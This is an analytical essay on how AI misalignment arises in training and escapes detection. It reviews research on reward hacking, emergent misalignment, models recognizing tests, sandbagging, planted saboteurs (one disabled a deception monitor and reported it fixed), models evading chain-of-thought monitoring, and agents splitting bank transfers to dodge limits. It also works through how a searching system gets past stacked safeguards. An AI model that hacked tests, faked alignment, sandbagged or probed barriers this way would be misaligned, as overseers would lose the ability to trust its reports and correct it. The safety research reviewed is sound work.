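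If Gui is right, repairing a training environment does not repair a model that has already trained in it. A leak in the environment may leave the model with a habit that lasts after the leak is fixed. In contrast, reopening a valve before the pumps fail removes the danger, because the closed valve is the whole fault.

The habit can also extend beyond the trick that earned the reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After further training on some exploits, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS models more often used exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not the researchers asked them to hack. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked.

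### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Training can produce unintended tendencies that have nothing to do with the training task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer in the data contained a security flaw and no comment about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also began to give disturbing answers to ordinary questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and suggesting a hitman to a user who complained about a husband.

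Another model scored the answers for harm. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments help show what caused the change. Models trained on secure code did not change this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. An assistant that secretly plants flaws in a stranger's software resembles a malicious character, and training may strengthen that whole character along with the habit of writing insecure code. The researchers got a similar effect by training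 on number sequences full of figures such as 666. A model had produced the sequences under instructions to be evil, but the training data left out those instructions.

Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers chose the eight questions behind the headline rate after seeing which gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code and on secure code and compared how each completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two of the 12 became more misaligned in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, including a Qwen model with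 397 billion parameters. The two results are consistent if larger models are more susceptible.

Researchers disagree about how easy emergent misalignment is to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping training early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. They call emergent misalignment an "avoidable training artifact". Betley and colleagues tracked a smaller Qwen model and found that the misaligned and normal versions diverged after about 40 training steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving, and they doubted that stopping early would be enough.

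Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. The original model's internal state before narrow training helped predict which questions would later get misaligned answers, so part of the susceptibility may come from earlier training.

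If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, emergent misalignment seems to depend more on how carefully a company trains its models. That suits an organizational explanation, since a careful company would stop training in time and a hurried one might not. But stopping in time depends on testing for the side effect, which requires someone to suspect it already. Emergent misalignment surprised even researchers in the field when Betley's team first found it.

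### Does reward hacking spread?

In the insecure-code experiments, researchers deliberately supplied bad examples, so the critics' argument needs evidence from something closer to ordinary training. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid provided some in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used coding environments from the company's real training process that were open to reward hacking. Because a model might not discover the hacks, the researchers described them to it, either in its instructions or by first training it on invented articles about them.

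The model learned to hack its coding tasks, and then behaved badly on unrelated tests. It pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, although nobody had rewarded any of this. Three measures reduced the problem: preventing the hacks, training the model for safety on a wide variety of tasks, and telling it during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. The success of the last measure, called inoculation prompting, supports the idea that a model learns something from what its behaviour appears to mean, so that taking a permitted shortcut gives it less practice at being an assistant that cheats.

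Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment exactly, because the model and the environments are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the design with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models trained on difficult programming contest problems where three hacks would work, including ending the program with a success code before the tests ran and returning an object that compared as equal to any answer.

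All four models learned to hack when their instructions described the hacks but told them not to use them. The wider misalignment was uneven. The worst runs in this setting had misalignment rates of only about 4 to 6 percent, averaged over six tests. When the researchers put the information into training documents instead, one run reached 12.8 percent, but most of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65 percent of the time.

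Training on articles about hacking also raised the misalignment score in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic's team had not seen. The most extreme individual answers came from runs in which the researchers had accidentally combined the two ways of teaching the hacks, the kind of setup error an accident investigator would look for.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and hints. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, in a wide range of coding environments, and both found hacks on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once it had many varied tests to defeat, it replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Both models then hacked more often in environments they had not trained in. Yet they showed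 almost no wider misalignment on the same six tests that Anthropic had used. The result held even when the researchers told the models during training that hacking was profoundly wrong and rewarded them for it anyway.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of useful tricks without acquiring a general disposition. The models were not immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples, as Betley's team had done. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have given a different result. It is also possible that reading about reward hacking, as Anthropic's model did, teaches a model to connect separate tricks with a bad character.

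Developers cannot easily break the link between reward hacking and broader misalignment by writing better documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gave a model about 56,000 invented documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. The experiment was small, with only 24 training steps in a standard run, but it suggests that documents about hacking may not determine what a model learns from practising it.

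Several groups, using different models and environments, have found that models trained with rewards for hacking also hack in new settings. That is enough to support the critics' claim that a fault can originate in training and spread beyond it. Whether hacking also makes a model generally malicious depends heavily on the model and on how it learned about the hacks. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal, which differs from the critics' picture of a system searching for ways to reach an unintended end.

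### Whether the theory assumes understood parts

Perrow listed limited understanding as one mark of a complex system, which counts against the idea that accident theory assumes understood parts. *Book Review*, a summary of *Normal Accidents* for a university course, explains that he distinguished assembling parts from transforming materials. Workers assembling a building or a car can see the pieces they put together. A chemical reaction or a turbulent flow transforms its materials out of sight, and engineers may know from experience that the process works without fully understanding why. Perrow thought that plants built around such processes were especially prone to system accidents.

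As the core overheated during the Three Mile Island accident, the zirconium metal around the fuel reacted with water and produced hydrogen. Perrow writes that the designers had not conceived of this reaction in such an accident, and that someone assured the governor's adviser that it would not happen. The hydrogen later exploded inside the containment building, producing about half the pressure the building could withstand.

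Training resembles a transformation process more than assembly. Developers control the ingredients and conditions and know from experience that the recipe works, but they can't watch the product take shape.

But Perrow's theory attributes accidents to the way failures interact, and it treats the individual failures as familiar. The sociologist John Downer made this point in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Engineers learn nothing new about valves when one sticks, he argued, which is why a normal accident rarely challenges what they know. Downer also noticed that accident theorists, including Perrow, assumed all other accidents were foreseeable in principle, so that perfect testing, measurement and inspection would leave only normal accidents. This observation is close to the critics' complaint, and Downer thought the assumption was wrong.

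His example was Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On April 28, 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. A flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, died, but the pilots managed to land.

Boeing's engineers had designed the aircraft's skin to tear safely. They divided it into panels ten inches square, with straps at the edges to redirect a crack so that a single panel would flap open and release the pressure. The design could tolerate a crack up to 40 inches long. The engineers knew that tiny cracks formed around the rivets as an aircraft aged, but they believed that none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. They were wrong about areas where the layers of the skin had separated and corroded, because a row of tiny cracks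 there could suddenly join into one too long for the straps to stop.

Downer called this an epistemic accident, an accident that happens because an engineering belief is false even though it was logical and well founded. Laboratory experiments and decades of experience had supported the belief about cracks. Downer also compared epistemic accidents with normal accidents.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
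|---|---|---|
| Could anyone have predicted it? | No | No |
| Where is it more likely? | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Is the same accident likely to happen again? | No | Yes |
| Does it challenge engineers' beliefs? | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it teach engineers something useful? | Very little | Yes |

The US National Transportation Safety Board did not accept that Aloha 243 was unforeseeable and blamed the airline's deficient maintenance. Aloha protested that it had met the regulator's requirements and that its practices were typical. So an organizational explanation was available even for Downer's chosen case, and investigators will probably find one for most AI failures too.

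Emergent misalignment would fit Downer's category well if it caused harm outside a laboratory. Developers had good reason to believe that narrow training would have narrow effects, but this was false for at least some models. The technology is new, different groups have seen the effect in different models, and the discovery has changed how researchers think about fine-tuning. A company that released such a model before Betley's team first published the finding in February 2025 might have done nothing its peers would have called careless.

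Downer later extended the argument to reactors, deep-sea drilling and nuclear deterrence in his book *Rational Accidents*, which holds that undetectable errors can survive even rigorous assessment. The critics are therefore right to challenge an assumption in much of the accident literature, but Downer, who works within that literature, had already rejected it.

### What is still different about a trained fault

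Three features of trained faults fit the organizational accident model less well, even with Downer's addition. The first is that the fault is a tendency, which can appear in settings that have little in common with the one that produced it. The false belief about the 737 concerned one kind of cracking under particular conditions, and once engineers understood those conditions, they knew where to look. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests may cheat at chess, as Yudelson and Ivanov's models did when they faced a strong chess program in an environment that allowed cheating. The tendency has limits, at least in current models. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often stopped after trying the first exploit they found, and they missed others that the researchers thought obvious. Still, no one could have listed the affected situations by examining the original training environments.

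All copies of a model also share its faults, much as a fleet of aircraft can share a design flaw. Boeing's method of gluing fuselage panels together caused trouble on many early 737s, and shared beliefs are one reason to expect an epistemic accident to recur. But aircraft age at different rates, so the first to fail can serve as a warning about the others. Copies of a model have identical parameters from the day of release. If a certain kind of task brings out a fault in one copy, it will tend to do so in every copy working on that kind of task, including a copy assigned to check the others.

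The most important difference is that a trained model has no specification for its parts. Boeing had written down what the skin of a 737 was supposed to do, so investigators could compare the torn fuselage with the 40-inch limit. The nearest thing to a specification in training is the reward, and a model that hacks the reward satisfies that specification.

Developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and anyone can see that copying an answer from a project's history goes against the spirit of a request to fix a bug. These descriptions help people judge a model's conduct, but an inspector cannot use them to find the faulty part of a model and replace it. Developers can retrain the model, but they must then rely on another reward and hope that the new training changes the underlying tendency as well as the behaviour they tested.

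## Defects that testing may not reveal

Developers who retrain a model to remove an unwanted behavior need to know whether the behavior is gone or has only stopped appearing in their tests. Whether they can find out by inspection depends on why a fault is hard to see.

### Three reasons a fault stays hidden

The operators at Three Mile Island could not follow events as they happened because their instruments misled them, but investigators later worked out what had gone wrong. AI agents that act faster than their supervisors can read cause the same difficulty. A full log of the agents' actions lets people reconstruct events, although perhaps too late to prevent the harm.

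Latent conditions, such as the closed backup valves at the same plant or the answers left in training environments, stay hidden only because nobody checks for them. People know what these faults would look like and could find them if they had the time and motive to look.

Nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its weights or calculations, even though developers can copy every weight and record every step of the calculations. That is far better access than anyone has to the inside of a running reactor. Inspectors therefore rely mainly on how the model behaves in tests, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness."

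Accident theory can accommodate defects that inspectors can't see. The cracks Downer describes in the Boeing 737 were too small to detect until shortly before they joined, but they grew at the same rate whether or not anyone was inspecting the plane. Workers are a closer parallel to misaligned AI, since they may follow the rules more carefully on the day an inspector visits. The usual remedy is an unannounced inspection, which for a model would be a test that looks just like ordinary use.

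### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves. If the model had an ordinary random fault that appeared in a fraction *p* of all cases, its chance of passing every test would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent when *p* exceeds about 0.1 percent. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that any such fault appears in fewer than about one case in a thousand.

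That is a weak guarantee by the standards of some industries. Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but offers the figure as an analogy, not a target for AI. Showing that an aircraft meets this standard by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. Aircraft makers rely instead on known failure rates for individual parts, which a trained model doesn't have.

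Now suppose the fault depends on whether the model recognizes a test. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is misaligned. A misaligned model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases it does not recognize as tests. An aligned model never misbehaves. Let π be the prior probability of misalignment, *q* the rate of misbehaviour, *r* the share of tests the model recognizes and *n* the number of tests. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

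$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid n \text{ clean tests}) = \frac{\pi\,[1-(1-r)q]^n}{\pi\,[1-(1-r)q]^n + (1-\pi)}$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a misaligned model passes one test. If the model recognizes every test, this equals 1, and the probability of misalignment stays at 1 percent however many tests the developer runs. If it recognizes 80 percent of the tests, it mistakes the other 600 for ordinary use. A misaligned model would misbehave in about six of those on average, and would have a 0.25 percent chance of passing them all.

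| Share of 3,000 tests recognized | Chance that a misaligned model passes them all | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 80% | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| 95% | 22% | 0.22% |
| 99% | 74% | 0.74% |
| 100% | 100% | 1% |

A few hundred convincing tests can therefore be very informative, even if the model sees through thousands of others.

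The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that graders notice every misdeed. It also assumes that the model's recognition of one test is independent of its recognition of the others, which is probably false because tests often share a style. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the model recognizes every test and a 20 percent chance that it recognizes none. It still recognizes 80 percent of tests on average, but a clean record now lowers the probability of misalignment only to 0.8 percent, more than 300 times the figure in the table.

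Testing can miss some faults even without evaluation awareness. If a misaligned model misbehaved in only 0.01 percent of cases and never recognized a test, 3,000 clean results would still leave a 0.74 percent probability of misalignment. Such a model would misbehave about a hundred times in a million tasks. Every hazardous industry has to deal with rare faults, so this part of the difficulty is not unique to AI.

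Navaie goes further and argues that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. This cannot be true under the assumptions above, in which an aligned model always passes, but it could be true if aligned models sometimes make mistakes. An aligned model that failed 0.1 percent of tests would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000. A misaligned model that recognized every test and took special care might always pass them all, in which case 3,000 passes would raise the probability of misalignment from 1 percent to about 17 percent. This requires the misaligned model to be more careful under test than an aligned one, but it gives evaluators a reason to be suspicious of a perfect score.

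### How often models recognize tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that this recognition affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of these remarks in versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although OpenAI had not trained it on such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply learned to call everything an alignment test.

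Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. In one experiment, they told the model that it was being tested and that a high score would block its release. Its reasoning about the test increased during training, but did not increase when they told it that a low score would block its release. The model therefore reasoned more about being tested when it had something to gain by doing badly.

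Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers who checked samples of real traffic confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies. These rates include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

A model can register that a prompt looks like a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six openly available models with a probe, a simple calculation that reads one property from a model's internal state. In all six, the probe distinguished test questions from real users' messages, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a separate model that read the six models' answers to 1,000 test questions found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. The probe's score also poorly predicted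 which answers would mention a test.

The probe may partly have detected the style of benchmark questions, which differ from ordinary chat in many ways. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed some models' internal states towards the "test" side, those models generally mentioned being tested more often. That suggests the internal signal influences what models write. Heidari and colleagues also cite an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because it so often stated that it was being tested.

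Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's rate of misbehaviour stayed high in many tests even as metagaming increased. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. But in one simulated task, a model wrote that the correct response might be to refuse, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. The worked example's assumption that a misaligned model always behaves well when it recognizes a test is therefore pessimistic for current models.

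Researchers get more direct evidence by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stating that it was in a test. The model then became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. When Anthropic later suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere, according to passages from its safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also wonder about tests when talking to real users.

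No single number such as 80 percent can describe a model's test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A developer could use the formula above only for a particular set of tests, and would have to estimate how often the model recognized those tests without stating this in its output.

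### Looking for planted faults

Some researchers directly measure how well inspection works by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by unintended means and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

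AI investigators did much worse on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic report that their agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, partly because it fixated on its early ideas. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

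Sheshadri and colleagues tested which tools help an AI investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained all of them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5 percent of the time using only conversation and 58 percent of the time with the best tool, which used a second model to produce varied prompts for the investigator.

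Tools for examining the models' internals had mixed results. With one kind of model that quietly opposed AI regulation, one tool raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. On the models hardest to audit, internal tools did worse on average than conversation alone. Sometimes the tools pointed to the fault and the investigator missed it. One model had learned to write programs that returned the answers the tests expected. A tool highlighted signs related to programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

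How a model acquired its fault strongly affected whether investigators found it. Across all tools, they found 51.3 percent of the faults in the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent in the hardest. An auditor of a real model would not know which group it resembled.

Inspection worked well when the fault was overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur disabled the part that detected deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent confident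 about each saboteur.

The automated agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged thousands of results. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Accident investigators would recognize this failure, since warnings about the relief valve at Three Mile Island were also lost among thousands of routine reports. But these saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors or notice tests, so the result is weak evidence about a model that does either.

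In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set the harder task of identifying models that sandbag, meaning that they hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. One team prepared two models that underperformed under certain conditions and three harmless ones with odd habits. After 160 hours of work, a second team of three or four people had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

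The investigators did better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. If the method works on real models, a developer could prevent hidden underperformance on a given test without detecting it. Taylor and colleagues caution that the type of sandbagging they planted may be unusually easy to remove, and that one team and ten models are too few for any statistical guarantee.

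Planted faults may also be a poor guide to natural ones, because a flaw researchers insert need not resemble the errors models make on their own (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026). Sheshadri and colleagues think narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted faults easier to find. Taylor and colleagues, however, think a model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that developed the habit by accident. So although the experiments show that skilled people can sometimes find a concealed aim, they don't give a detection rate that a developer could apply to a new model.

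### Whether written reasoning reveals intent

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use other models to read it for signs of misconduct, which can expose what behaviour alone would hide. In the Anthropic audit, a saboteur refused an unauthorized request to release another AI system outside the company. It was right to refuse, but its reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotage and noted that, if this was a test, refusing might win it more freedom later.

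Developers can rely on such evidence only if models keep writing down their reasons. In one of OpenAI's tests, which pressed o3 to falsify records, the share of runs with misbehaviour fell from 95.2 percent before the last stages of training to 0.7 percent in the released model. Metagaming in its reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders.

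*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. The researchers studied models from the same family at different stages of training. Over training, the models reasoned more about graders, but the signs of reward-seeking that researchers could read in their reasoning stayed roughly flat. The researchers then used a method that trained the models on invented documents and did not depend on their written reasoning, and found that reward-seeking rose with training, as expected. They think the most plausible explanation for the difference is that long reasoning about the test makes it hard to attribute the final action to any one motive.

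Models' explanations can be unreliable even when no one suspects concealment. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested whether four leading models would check for hazards before acting. The severity of the possible harm and the burden of checking influenced this most, but the models' stated reasons did not reliably show which factors mattered.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which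 it told the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI as saying that its standard tests also showed a decline in incriminating information.

OpenAI also reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company takes this as evidence of better alignment, which may be right, but if the monitor relied on the model's reasoning as well as its actions, some of the drop could have come from reasoning that revealed less. A few days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

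Reading a model's internal state could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analysis of its internals indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. This is closer to evidence of intent than a behavioural test can provide. The system card also reports that Mythos 5 often recognizes tests and does not always mention it. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, however, probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model but also flagged harmless ones.

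Narayanan and Kapoor answered the critics partly by pointing to developers' ability to look inside their models. The experiments partly support them, because internal tools sometimes reveal what investigators miss by talking to a model. But a clean internal scan isn't yet proof that the model is safe, because the tools work worst on some of the models that investigators already find hardest to audit.

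Some of the difficulty comes from how companies organize inspection. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 because most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

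Navaie found that none of the ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are a small basis for judging a field. Still, companies and researchers could fix the lack of independent checks without any advance in reading weights, by giving outsiders the models, the reasoning and the time to check.

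## Safeguards against chance and safeguards against search

Developers who can't fully trust an inspection add more safeguards, hoping that one will stop what another misses. A company might train its model to refuse harmful requests, have a second model monitor its actions, restrict its access to files and networks, and require a person to approve anything risky. How well these safeguards work together depends on why they fail. In Reason's model, the holes line up by chance, but a misaligned system might search for them, an adversarial element that Navaie says high-reliability engineering "largely does not face".

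### Errors, workarounds and evasion

The ways a system can get past a safeguard differ greatly in what they require of the system. In a blind error, it does something harmful without taking the safeguard into account. In a workaround, a safeguard blocks its task and it finds another route. In evasion, it predicts what its overseers will notice and adjusts its behaviour to avoid detection. Only evasion involves anything like an intention to defeat oversight, whereas a workaround needs only a task, an obstacle and some ability to try alternatives.

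Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, saw both errors and workarounds in a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get under the cap. When a model could only write text, it refused a request to move $2,000 and cited the limit. With a working transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000 in a version of the bank that recorded violations but let them through. In a version that blocked violations, it tried to send the full $2,000 and failed.

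The split payment is a workaround, and the $2,000 attempt is closer to a blind error. The example doesn't show why a model does one or the other. The researchers gave the model the same information in both versions and removed the randomness from its output, so the difference is puzzling.

Nobody had encouraged the models to get around the rules. With the tool, Llama 3.1 broke them or tried to in 63 percent of plain requests, and in 85 percent of requests that described the payment ambiguously, for instance as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B followed the rules on every plain request but failed to on 76 percent of the ambiguous ones. Both are older models and the study covers only one kind of task, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

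Much of the clearest evidence of evasion comes from models that researchers trained or told to evade, such as Anthropic's planted saboteurs and GPT-6 Astra when told to avoid monitoring. An exception is Anthropic's reward-hacking model, which feigned agreement with its trainers though nobody had trained it to.

### Independent barriers and common causes

Suppose a harmful action has to get past four barriers, and each one fails to stop it 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one barrier makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all four fail is

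$$0.01^4 = 10^{-8},$$

or one in a hundred million. Even a system that made 1,000 separate attempts would have only about one chance in 100,000 of getting through.

Similar barriers are rarely independent. Four pumps may share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew or a room that floods. When several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, one of three common-cause models that the NRC lists in its risk-assessment handbook. It divides each barrier's failure probability *p* into two parts. A share *β* comes from a cause that disables every barrier at once, and the rest comes from faults that strike one barrier at a time. For *n* barriers,

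$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^n.$$

If the common-cause share is 10 percent, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and the separate faults contribute about 0.0000000066. The total is about one in a thousand, 100,000 times the figure for independent barriers. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, describes the model as neglecting coincidences of separate faults. Adding a fifth barrier of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would disable it too.

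Over 1,000 fresh attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The 63 percent figure assumes that the attempts are fresh, meaning that each has its own independent chance of meeting the shared cause, and that nobody repairs the safeguards or stops the system along the way. If the shared cause is a lasting condition, such as a configuration mistake that disabled every monitor before the first attempt, it affects all 1,000 attempts or none of them, and the chance stays at 0.1 percent. The 63 percent figure fits better when the shared cause is a type of action that all four safeguards misjudge, because a long and varied series of attempts will probably include an action of that type.

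This calculation doesn't require the system to know that the barriers exist. A model that took 1,000 dangerous actions by accident would have the same 63 percent chance of doing harm. Nuclear engineers have long included common-cause failures in their event trees, diagrams that trace an accident from barrier to barrier, so accident methods can handle this part of the problem.

### What search adds

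A system that searches for a way past safeguards can need far fewer attempts than it would take to get past them by chance. Suppose there are four barriers, and each try at a barrier has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If the system can tell when it has passed a barrier, and stays past it while it works on the next, it needs an average of 100 tries at each, or 400 in all. If it had to pass all four in one try and start again after every failure, it would need an average of 100 million. A combination lock with four dials of 100 positions has the same weakness if it clicks whenever a dial is in the right place, because a thief can then set the dials one at a time.

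The figure of 400 depends on several assumptions:

- Each try differs enough from the last to have its own 1 percent chance.
- The system learns whether a try has worked.
- The barriers stand one behind another. If four monitors judge the same action and return a single verdict, the system can't beat them one by one.
- Blocked tries cost the system little, because nobody responds by repairing the barrier or shutting the system down.

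Some designs meet several of these conditions for good reasons. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks each action of a computer-using AI agent before the agent carries it out. If the guardrail judges the action unsafe or unrelated to the task, it returns feedback, and the agent proposes another action from the same point. This lets an honest agent recover from a mistake, but an agent searching for a way past the guardrail would also keep its place and receive a hint. The design therefore limits retries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of passing a barrier, the chance of passing four barriers with five tries at each is $(1-0.99^5)^4$, or about 6 in a million. With 100 tries at each, it is about 16 percent.

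Responding to blocked tries can protect a system even without a fixed limit. Suppose each blocked try has a probability *d* of leading someone to stop the system for good. The chance that the system passes one barrier before that happens is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d},$$

and its chance of passing all four is the fourth power of that number.

| Chance that a blocked try leads someone to stop the system | Chance that the system gets past all four barriers |
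|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 10% | 0.007% |
| 100% | 0.000001% |

If nobody responds to blocked attempts, four barriers only delay a system that is searching for a way through. The same barriers protect very well if even one in ten blocked attempts leads people to stop the system.

Organizations can easily overlook blocked violations. On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama tried to make forbidden transfers 82 percent of the time when the simulated bank blocked them, but completed them only 41 percent of the time when the bank let them through. An auditor who counted only completed violations would have seen half as many. Maas doubted that people would always recognize a near miss in AI, but a blocked transfer is a clear near miss, and a high-reliability organization would investigate it.

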